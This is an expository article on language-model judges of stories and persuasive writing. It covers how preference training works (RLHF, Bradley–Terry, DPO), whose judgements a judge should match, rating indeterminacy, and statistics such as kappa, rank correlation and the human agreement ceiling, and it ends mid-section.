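# Language models as judges of creative and persuasive writing: how far training on human preferences carries over

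## Judge models and what preference training teaches them

In machine learning, a judge is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two, in place of a human rater. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and to provide the reward when training other models. They have usually trained the judge itself, at some stage, on records of which answers people preferred. Someone can check a judge's verdict on a sum or a piece of code against the right answer, but stories, prose style and persuasive arguments have no right answer.

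Suppose a developer gives a model two short stories written for the same prompt on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, and asks which is better. Both are grammatical, follow the prompt and run to about 550 words. The model answers "A". The closest thing to a correct answer is the story readers preferred, as measured by upvotes. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used upvotes to build a test of 2,480 story pairs, then read 50 pairs to see what the winners had in common. Winners often had a twist or a good joke. In one, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness instead of war. Many losers felt dry or were hard to finish, such as a science-fiction story with too many characters for its length. Some losers had grammatical errors, but errors did not generally separate losers from winners, so a judge that is mainly good at finding mistakes would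 have little basis for choosing between them.

### From base model to preference data

A base model is trained on a very large amount of writing, much of it from the web, to predict the next piece of text from the text so far. Given a story prompt, it may continue with a story or with more prompts. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the classic method, which turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields pairs of answers with a winner and a loser, which are known as preference data. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine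 yields 36.

The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to predict how much the contractors would like the answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant answered a further set of prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm shifted the assistant towards answers with higher scores. The algorithm also penalised the assistant for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version, to guard against over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising but the quality does not. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

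Human contractors now supply less of the preference data used in training than they once did. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a move towards labels from other models, because these cost less and vary less. A recent preference label may therefore be a model's prediction of what a person would have chosen.

### Turning choices into scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each text gets a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers text A to text B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

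$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0. The logistic function σ turns that gap into 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person picks A. If the person did pick A, the loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize) is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picked B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training changes the scores more, raising B's relative to A's. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results because the gap is the same, so a reward score is meaningful only when compared with another.

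The formula also assumes that each text has a single underlying score. If 73 of 100 readers pick A over B, the best fit is a gap of about 1.0 between the two scores, whether all 100 were mildly torn or 73 loved A and 27 hated it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is that RLHF, with its penalty for drift, has a known best solution for any given scoring rule. Take the reference model (the version before preference training), multiply the probability of each answer *y* to a prompt *x* by exp(*r*/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the score gives

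$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where π is the trained model, π_ref the reference model and *Z* the rescaling term. *Z* depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. What is left goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the same loss as before now trains the assistant itself. In effect, direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, measured from where both started. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler code and steadier training than RLHF. It also leaves behind what Rafailov and colleagues call an implicit reward model, since anyone with both sets of probabilities can compute a score from them.

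### Three kinds of judge

A zero-shot judge is a general-purpose model that is given a prompt but no training for the task. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a typical one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They gave the model a question and two answers, told it to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and asked for a short explanation followed by A, B or a tie. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change what the model is asked to judge. In some prompts, Fein and colleagues asked for a comparison of imagery and tension, while in others they asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, which is a prediction about a particular group of readers.

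A scalar reward model gives each text a single number. To build one, researchers take a language model, replace the layer that outputs words with a layer that outputs one value, and train it with the loss above. As *JudgeBench* (2024) points out, such a model scores each answer independently, and the higher score wins. The order of the two texts therefore cannot matter. The model also gives no reasons for its scores. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticizes existing reward models for stories on this point, because their scores don't show a writer or a model in training why one story beat another.

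A generative reward model also trains on preference data but writes its verdict as text. Fein and colleagues built two versions. One outputs only the letter A or B, and the other first writes out reasoning, which it learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1. Like a zero-shot judge, a generative reward model reads two texts and replies in words, but it has been trained to choose between them.

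### Writing and picking

Preference training changes what a model writes. It may also change what the model picks when prompted to act as a judge, but that is a separate claim, and people often conflate the two. Zheng and colleagues do so in their introduction, where they reason that chat models "already exhibit strong human alignment" because many have gone through RLHF, and can therefore stand in for human raters. But the basic RLHF recipe rewards the assistant for its answers to users, not for choosing correctly between two answers. Any improvement in its judging has to come indirectly, through parts of the model used for both answering and judging.

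Evidence from 2024 suggests that DPO does not reliably close this gap, even though the model it trains can also be used as a scorer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often preference-tuned models give the preferred text of a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. For most of the leading models of the time, the figure was below 60% on common datasets, where chance is 50%. The paper attributes this to the DPO objective, which is bad at correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model. A probability is not a verdict given in reply to a prompt, so this result does not settle how well such models judge. It does mean that a model can produce text people like without ranking texts the way people do.

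*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test, because it follows models' writing and judging together through the stages of training. Post-training made the models' writing more predictable, meaning the next word was easier to guess, but it barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. When asked which story was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that both base models passed. On scrambled text, some trained judges stopped distinguishing between the options and defaulted to one answer position. These failures count against the view that preference training is what makes a good judge. However, predictability is only one property of prose, and the judges' verdicts may have moved closer to human readers' in ways this comparison would miss.

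An older experiment, in an appendix by Zheng and colleagues, tested Vicuna-13B, an open model that had learned to chat by imitating conversations shared by ChatGPT users. It had learned to write answers that were respectable for the time, but not to choose between them. As a zero-shot judge it was close to useless. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it kept its verdict in at most 16% of cases, and it often failed to produce a readable verdict. They then trained it on 20,000 human votes to pick the winner. Its consistency rose to 65%, and it agreed with people 85.5% of the time, excluding ties. The experiment doesn't test RLHF, because Vicuna had never had preference training as a writer.

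A model can also be capable of better writing than it produces by default. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models on emotional support. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale for withholding advice when appropriate. Instructing GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its score by more than that difference.

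### What the preferences are about

Even when a model is trained to pick between answers, it remains unclear which qualities the data rewards. The InstructGPT data included creative work. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the prompts, and one illustrative example asks for a story about a bear who befriends a seal. But Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for their skill at spotting harmful output. Apart from an overall rating from 1 to 7, the contractors' labels for each answer covered problems such as missed instructions, made-up facts, violent content and harmful advice, and none concerned style.

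The resulting reward model predicted the choices of the contractors it had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the model did about as well as could be expected, but we can't tell from its accuracy which differences between answers it was using. Suppose that in 80 pairs out of 100, one answer has an obvious fault and people always reject it. A model that finds every fault and guesses on the other 20 pairs will score 90% overall, but only 50% on pairs of stories without such faults.

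Nobody has measured that proportion for preference data in general, but several projects have looked at what the data contains. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had annotators justify each choice in a sentence or two and sorted the justifications by keyword, so that "accurate" counts towards correctness. A scheme like this will find correctness far more easily than voice or rhythm. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders instead of categories fixed in advance. These networks break a text's numerical representation into separate features that a person can name. The paper found that a small number of features carried most of the preference signal across seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten per dataset and gave the use of several paragraphs with headers as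 an example. The method also distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. That distinction matters a good deal for fiction, because if no two answers in a dataset differ in narrative voice, the data cannot show whether annotators care about it.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) draws the strongest conclusion, that current RLHF methods mainly learn to detect objective errors. It cites reward models' 95% accuracy on the objective tasks of a standard benchmark, compared with an average of 52.7% for four scalar reward models on creative pairs matched for correctness and length. The two results come from different sets of pairs, not the same set before and after matching, so error detection is a likely but unproven explanation for the drop.

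What a model learns from preferences can spread well beyond its training examples, which supports the case for carry-over. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and about computer code, although its training data contained very little of either. A judge's taste may instead come from pretraining, since a base model's training text includes book reviews and many arguments about novels. If so, post-training only has to preserve that taste, which would fit with base models passing a check that their post-trained versions failed.

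### The 2023 agreement result

Much of the confidence in judge models comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes in two settings. The first, MT-bench, is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten each on writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The second, Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users put a question of their own to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The researchers sampled 3,000 of its votes.

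On the first turn of MT-bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%. In the Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them. A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it sides with the majority. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters.

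The 85% agreement rate is a fair result for chat answers in 2023, but it covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. The rest involved a tie, or a GPT-4 verdict that changed with the order of the answers, which the researchers counted as a tie. Agreement also ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, and the pool included LLaMA-13B, a base model with no post-training. A comparison of two competent stories belongs at the 70% end. When the researchers gave the judge two similar answers from the same model and swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same 86% of the time on mathematics and coding but only 42% of the time on writing.

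The study also didn't test taste separately. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure. One of their sample writing tasks is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Anyone can check that second part without an opinion about prose. They also didn't compare GPT-4 with its base model as a judge, so their results don't show whether preference training produced the agreement they found.

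Newer checks give similar numbers, again on tasks judged largely on usefulness or correctness. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) used the small model GPT-5-nano to judge the helpfulness of answers to engineering and cooking questions. The model agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, within the range at which people agreed with one another. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of research plans, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.44. The experts also marked whether plans met each item of a rubric. The three judge models were much more likely than the experts to find fault, agreeing with 89% to 98% of the experts' "violated" marks but only 22% to 49% of their "satisfied" marks.

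Three questions are still open for stories, style and argument. Do models trained on human preferences predict how people judge subjective quality? How can anyone check this when people disagree among themselves? How does the writing of other models change when developers train them to score highly with a judge model?

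## Whose judgement the model should predict

Anyone who builds or checks a model judge first has to decide whose verdicts it should match. With fiction, that choice can reverse the result, since trained writers and ordinary readers have compared the same pairs of passages and, on average, picked opposite winners.

### Writers and readers on the same passages

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, hired 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts per author. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works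 of each of 30 living authors.

The 28 writers then judged human–AI pairs without knowing which passage was which, and never saw their own work. Another 516 college-educated readers, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, also judged pairs blind. For one question, the judges chose the better-written passage. For another, they saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style.

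| Question and readers | Chose AI (prompted) | Chose AI (fine-tuned) | Agreement (prompted) | Agreement (fine-tuned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better written: MFA writers | 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Better written: general readers | 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Closer in style: MFA writers | 29% | 74% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Closer in style: general readers | 51% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Agreement here means Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. The shares for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios. Each odds ratio *R* is the odds of picking the AI passage divided by the odds of picking the human one. In a two-way choice those odds are inverses of each other, so the share of choices that went to the AI passage is √*R*/(1+√*R*). The writers' ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore gives a share of 27%.

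A judge that matched general readers on the quality of prompted passages would have disagreed with most of the writers' choices. After fine-tuning, the two groups had the same preference, though it was stronger among general readers. The last two columns show that the writers agreed with one another to a fair degree, while two general readers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement among general readers to diverse tastes, but careless clicking would also produce it, and kappa can't be used to distinguish the two causes.

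The reasons people gave suggest that general readers and writers meant different things by "better written". In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed written explanations from the same experiment, using a smaller group of 131 general readers. These readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) describes a similar split over very short Spanish stories, where occasional readers paid more attention to readability and entertainment than to form.

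Expert labels can also reflect things other than the quality of the writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, the writers were less likely to pick those with higher Pangram scores, and this effect was much weaker for general readers. A judge trained on the writers' choices in the prompted condition could therefore do well just by recognising AI prose, and would then go wrong on the fine-tuned passages. The writers were also judging work by other members of their own small group, so some of their preference for human passages may be a taste for what MFA programmes teach.

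Readers' preferences vary even more across studies. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, brought together five sets of stories with ratings from 101 readers. Business students preferred the AI text 57.59% of the time in one set, and literary experts 2.16% of the time in another. Most of that gap can't be attributed to expertise, because the two groups read different texts. The students compared film synopses by a small fine-tuned model with synopses by average writers, while the experts compared stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 with stories from *The New Yorker*. The experiment with the MFA writers is better evidence of the effect of expertise, since both groups read the same pairs.

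### Where the labels come from

Readers already vote on stories and editors already accept or reject them, so these judgements are the cheapest labels to collect. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million of them on 2.8 million texts, from jokes to patents, including 5.7 million upvotes on about 96,000 stories from r/WritingPrompts. A story's upvotes depend not only on how many readers liked it enough to click but also on how many saw it, which depends partly on when the author posted it and how popular the prompt was. Genre can also mislead a model. If horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, a model may learn to score first-person stories higher.

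Spangher and colleagues estimated how much of this gets into a trained model. They measured how often the model ranked a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, where chance is 0.5. The figure fell from 0.79 towards 0.73 as they removed the influence of features they judged, partly on a language model's advice, to have little to do with quality. These features therefore accounted for about a fifth of the model's apparent skill at predicting votes. Luck and timing that leave no trace in the text remain in the labels as noise.

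Other records show what people did with a text, such as following a serial, putting an article on the most-read list or citing a paper. These are also easy to collect, and exposure affects them as it affects votes. They can differ from expert selection even for the same kind of work. In academic publishing, Spangher and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation, 0.47, between how well various features predicted citations and how well they predicted prizes. A book deal also reflects the publisher's view of the market. For persuasive writing, the natural behavioural label is belief change, which is harder to collect because researchers have to question people before and after they read.

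Paid comparisons let the researcher choose the readers and the question. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their MFA writers $75 for ten judgements of quality, or $7.50 each, and $100 for ten judgements of style. They paid general readers about $15 an hour, or $1.25 per comparison if each one took five minutes, which is a guess. For the prompted models, they used 19 general readers and three writers per pair, so judging the quality of each pair would have cost about $24 with general readers and $22.50 with experts. A single judgement from a general reader is much cheaper than one from an expert, but the saving can disappear when a researcher needs enough readers to see which way a varied group leans.

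Raters' expectations of a model can also affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models. Each person first read a page that described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. Before using the model, people who read the flattering description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed over three tasks but did not close, although the description had no effect on the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5. The paper also applies this finding to public leaderboards. This goes beyond the experiment, in which people thought they knew which model they were rating. Hiding the source of each text, as Chatbot Arena does, should remove much of the effect.

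With a rubric, raters judge a text against specific criteria. Raters used one to label the 1,800 pairs in *Beyond Correctness*, and the experts who read the *New Yorker* stories answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each text. Such labels measure how well a text meets the criteria of whoever wrote the rubric, and trained raters can apply those criteria more consistently than they can answer "which is better?". Whether the labels also capture what readers like depends on the readers. Spangher and colleagues compared a model that saw only scores on written criteria with one trained on the full text. The criteria-only model predicted experts' best-of lists as well as the full-text model did, but for crowd-rated stories it captured only 57% of the preference that the full-text model could predict. A rubric therefore seems a reasonable substitute for experts' judgement but a poor one for a crowd's,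 though expert selections were often hard to predict by any method.

Experts can also show a preference by rewriting. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, and treated each edited version as better than its draft. An edit ties the preference to particular phrases, and because both versions have the same subject, subject matter affects the comparison less than it would between two separate stories. Editing also takes an expert longer than clicking on the better of two texts. But because the edited version is always labelled better, a model can learn to detect signs of human revision, whether or not the revision helped.

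The same paper's benchmark for testing judges combines four sets of expert labels with one set of crowd votes, which supplies 41% of the 4,729 pairs. A single accuracy figure for the whole benchmark therefore averages agreement with experts and agreement with the crowd, whose tastes may conflict.

### When a rater would accept either answer

Even after the raters have been chosen, an even split in their answers can mean either that their tastes differ or that they have no preference. Suppose a researcher shows 100 people two pairs of story endings and asks which ending in each pair is better. For the first pair, 50 people would accept only ending A and the other 50 only ending B. For the second, all 100 find both endings perfectly good and pick at random because they have to choose. Both pairs would get a split of about 50 to 50.

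Item Y is an example of what Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call rating indeterminacy, where the instructions leave room for a single rater to find more than one answer reasonable. Raters are usually given a forced choice, which allows only one answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every reasonable answer, and call the selected answers a response set. On item X, half the raters would select only A and half only B, while on item Y everyone would select both.

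Their model of how a label comes about separates real disagreement, rater error and the effect of forcing a choice:

$$p = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here θ lists the shares of raters whose careful answer would be "only A", "only B" or "either". The error matrix *E* gives the chances that someone who holds one of these views reports another, through inattention or a misreading. The translation matrix *F* gives the chances of each final pick. Someone who accepts only A picks A, and someone who accepts either has to break the tie somehow. The result, *p*, is the split the researcher sees. With no errors and even tie-breaking, items X and Y work out as

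$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & \tfrac12\\ 0 & 1 & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad F\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=F\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 0\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

Rater error can look like disagreement in the same way. If all the raters would accept only A, but a fifth of them misread the question and choose B, the split is 80 to 20, the same as if a fifth really preferred B. Response sets don't fix this, since people can tick the wrong boxes too. Asking the same raters again on another day would help show which answers they stand by.

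Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover the response sets from *p* only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every combination of reasonable answers has its own option. A comparison of two stories therefore needs a "tie" option and instructions that tell raters exactly when to use it. Without that option, infinitely many mixtures of firm preferences and indifference could produce the same split. Collecting more forced choices won't fix this, nor will keeping the percentages instead of the majority.

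The problem affects the choice of judge because models and people may choose differently when two answers are both acceptable. Suppose ten online comments are toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. If human raters always choose "harmless" and a judge always chooses "toxic", their forced choices never agree, although both would have ticked both boxes every time. Models did vary in this respect when they judged the fluency of summaries. The researchers estimated that a model that had answered "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

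In the final version of the study, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They selected a judge in the usual way, by its agreement with forced-choice labels, then checked how well it did at practical tasks such as filtering out unwanted text. It performed up to 31% worse than the judge they would have selected using response sets. In a toxicity task reported in an earlier version, Mistral Small was the best judge but ranked second from last under forced choice.

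Their preferred measure compares the share of raters who accept each answer with the share of repeated judge runs that accept it, and averages the squared differences. A judge that always ticks both boxes has no error on Y, where everyone accepts both endings. On X, where only half the raters accept each ending, its squared differences add up to 0.5. The measure doesn't require response sets for the whole collection. A sample of 100 items with both kinds of rating was enough to estimate how people broke ties, and judges chosen using that estimate did almost as well.

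The 31% should be applied to fiction with some caution. The tasks were mostly not creative and covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency, fluency and toxicity. The researchers also had no response sets from the human raters, so they simulated a range of ways people might have broken ties, and the size of the loss depends on that range. They also assumed in their model that all raters break ties on a given item in the same way. This seems doubtful for literature, since an MFA graduate and an occasional reader who both find two endings acceptable may well favour different ones.

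Forced choice can also record a reader's slight preference between two endings they find acceptable. "Select every reasonable answer" loses that preference, which for stories may be exactly what a developer wants to know. Asking both questions, at least on a sample, records the preference and shows how many readers would also accept the other ending.

### The majority, the distribution or one reader

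After choosing the raters and the question, developers must still decide whether the judge should predict what most people in a group would pick, how the group's opinions divide, or what one particular person would pick.

The majority's judgement is the obvious target when one decision has to serve everyone, as when a magazine has room for one story. A few ratings per pair are enough to produce a label, and individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But majority labels also overstate how widely a preference is shared. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred human passages to prompted AI passages in 82.7% of cases, while the odds ratio in the other paper implies that about 73% of individual choices favoured the human passage. The two figures are consistent if the higher one counts each pair by the majority vote of its three expert readers, since 124 of 150 pairs is 82.7%. A judge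 trained on majority labels would not learn that one of the three experts disagreed in many of those pairs.

The majority also depends on who is in the pool. Each pair of passages in the prompted condition had three expert readers and 19 general readers. On quality, experts chose the AI passage 27% of the time and general readers chose it 57% of the time. Counting all 22 readers equally, about 53% of choices went to the AI passage, but with enough experts in the pool the majority would have gone to the other passage.

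Predicting the distribution avoids treating a split of 51 to 49 like one of 99 to 1. It also leaves the decision to whoever uses the judge, an argument Guerdan and colleagues make for response sets. On item Y an editor can choose either ending at random, but on X a random choice leaves half the readers with an ending they would reject, so the editor might prefer to commission a third. Predicting the distribution requires more readers per text, since three experts can produce only four possible splits, from 3–0 to 0–3, too few to measure how an audience divides. The distribution also has to come from response sets or a well-defined tie option, or X and Y will look alike again.

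The model should predict one reader's judgement when it works for one person, such as an editor who wants help with a pile of submissions. Another general reader's choice is almost no guide to that person's, because agreement between general readers on quality was 0.08. Marco and colleagues described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in sentiment, and trained a separate model for each of their 101 readers to predict which of two stories that person had rated higher. Many readers had rated only a few texts, so the researchers turned each person's ratings into pairs to get enough training examples.

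Grouping readers by the features that best predicted their choices produced two profiles. Readers in the first, mostly laypeople, gave weight to readability and sentence structure. Readers in the second, mostly experts, gave weight to themes, rhetorical variety and emotional movement. The profiles may partly reflect the texts, because each set of stories had its own readers, and a feature that hardly varies within a set can't predict anyone's choices there. Still, they suggest that a developer who can't collect hundreds of labels from every user can instead predict how opinion divides within a named group, such as literary editors or readers of a particular forum, and report the result for that group alone.

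## Measuring agreement between a judge and people

A short-story magazine that wants a judge to predict its subscribers' choices can test the judge on a sample of those choices. The pairs of stories in the sample need to resemble the ones the judge will be used on. Zheng and colleagues found much higher agreement on lopsided pairs than on close ones, so a test with too many hopeless stories would overstate the judge's agreement with subscribers. Researchers sometimes choose items unevenly on purpose, for instance to cover a judge's whole range of scores, and then have to weight them to match their natural frequencies. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people checked a judge on 168 images chosen this way. Without the weights, one estimate of the judge's bias would have shifted by more than 0.38 points.

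Next, several subscribers rate each pair without seeing one another's answers or the judge's. With only one rating per pair, the editor can't tell a judge's mistake from a reader's unusual taste. Half the readers should see story A first and half story B, and the judge should see both orders. If its verdict flips with the order, it has shown no preference, and the editor can count that as half a match. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a study of AI-written arguments, switched the order in this way. They also included two pairs in which they had deliberately spoiled one argument, and about 6% of their recruits failed at least one of these checks.

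The editor can then compute the agreement, work out its margin of error and compare it with the human ceiling.

### Pair accuracy, kappa and rank correlation

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the text that people preferred. It's easy to interpret, but a judge can score high without assessing quality. For example, a program that detects AI prose and always picks the other passage would have matched the MFA writers' preferences in 82.7% of the prompted cases.

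Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides answered at random but kept their usual rates for each answer. Say an editor and a judge each reject 90% of submissions and agree on 88% of them. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is 0.33. If both rejected half the submissions, the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76. Kappas from tests with different rejection rates are therefore hard to compare.

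Kappa also depends on how the researcher names the options. If the options are "human" and "AI", a program that always picks the human passage has an expected agreement of 82.7%, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. If the options are "first" and "second", with the passages in shuffled order, the same verdicts give an expected agreement of 50% and a kappa of 0.65. Krippendorff's alpha, like Fleiss' kappa, works for more than two raters. When raters use two options about equally often, all three statistics are roughly 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the rate at which two raters agree.

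Rank correlation suits judges that give scores. Spearman's ρ compares the order in which the judge and the people rank the texts. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. It ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that gives every story two points too many can still have a perfect ρ. It is therefore a poor check for a judge that has to apply a fixed pass mark. The ordinary correlation between scores has the same limitation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation with human scores of at least 0.80. Only 27 of those 36 also had a kappa in line with human raters'.

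Rank correlation also becomes unreliable when most texts get nearly the same score. In their study of emotional support, Huang and colleagues compared their judges' scores with people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, many of which were near the top. A version of Spearman's ρ that doesn't fully correct for ties gave about 0.40. Kendall's τ, a related statistic that handles ties properly, gave 0.15. τ is usually lower than ρ, but by less than this.

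### Sampling error

With *n* independent pairs and an agreement rate *p*, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a judge's agreement with people is near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way on a test of 1,200 pairs and about 30 on a test of 11. Being right on eight of 11 pairs is weak evidence that a judge is better than chance, since coin flips would do at least that well 11% of the time.

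The formula understates the uncertainty when the same text appears in many pairs. In one of Bamberger and colleagues' comparisons, each argument appeared in roughly 15 to 25 pairs, so one unusually good argument could affect the results of all its pairs. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole arguments instead of single comparisons. A test with many stories but few readers has a similar problem, because one eccentric reader affects a large share of the labels.

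### The human ceiling

If readers disagree about a pair, no judge can match all of them. Suppose that a share ½ + *d* of readers prefer the more popular text in a pair, where *d* lies between 0 and ½. Two randomly chosen readers then agree with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12 + d\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12 - d\right)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2d^2$$

The best possible predictor always picks the more popular text, and matches one random reader with probability ½ + *d*. Averaged over all pairs, readers agree with one another at a rate *a* = ½ + 2·mean(*d*²), and the best predictor scores ½ + mean(*d*). An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, so mean(*d*) is at most √mean(*d*²), which equals ½√(2*a* − 1). This gives the ceiling:

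$$\text{best match with one random reader} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If two readers agree on 56% of pairs, a judge that doesn't know who is reading can match a random reader on at most 67% of pairs. A judge that knows the reader's taste could do better.

The true ceiling may be lower. A judge can reach 67% only if every pair splits readers about 67 to 33. If readers were unanimous on 12% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree with one another 56% of the time, but the best possible judge would also score only 56%. The ceiling lies between the agreement rate *a* and the formula's upper bound. The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices with almost the same accuracy. By this formula, a better reward model might have reached as much as 84%.

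Another way to estimate the ceiling is to take the average share of raters who sided with the majority on each pair. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, gets 74.1% this way from panels of five. Small panels inflate the figure a great deal. A majority of five is always at least three, so even raters choosing at random would average 69%.

When the target is an average score, the ceiling depends on how many ratings go into it. If two raters' scores correlate at *r*, the mean of *k* raters has a reliability of

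$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

and no judge can be expected to correlate with that mean at more than √*R*ₖ. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimated this ceiling for ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph. It rose from 0.366 with one rating per image to 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. A judge's correlation with people can therefore more than double without any change to the judge, just because the researcher hired more raters.

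### Comparing like with like

This matters for several papers that compare how often a judge agrees with the group to how often one person agrees with another. In one of them, Bamberger and colleagues had 288 American readers choose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each reader saw ten of the 50 pairs. Two readers agreed 56.0% of the time, while the judge, GPT-5-mini, matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs. The paper describes the judge's figure as "substantially above the human pairwise baseline".

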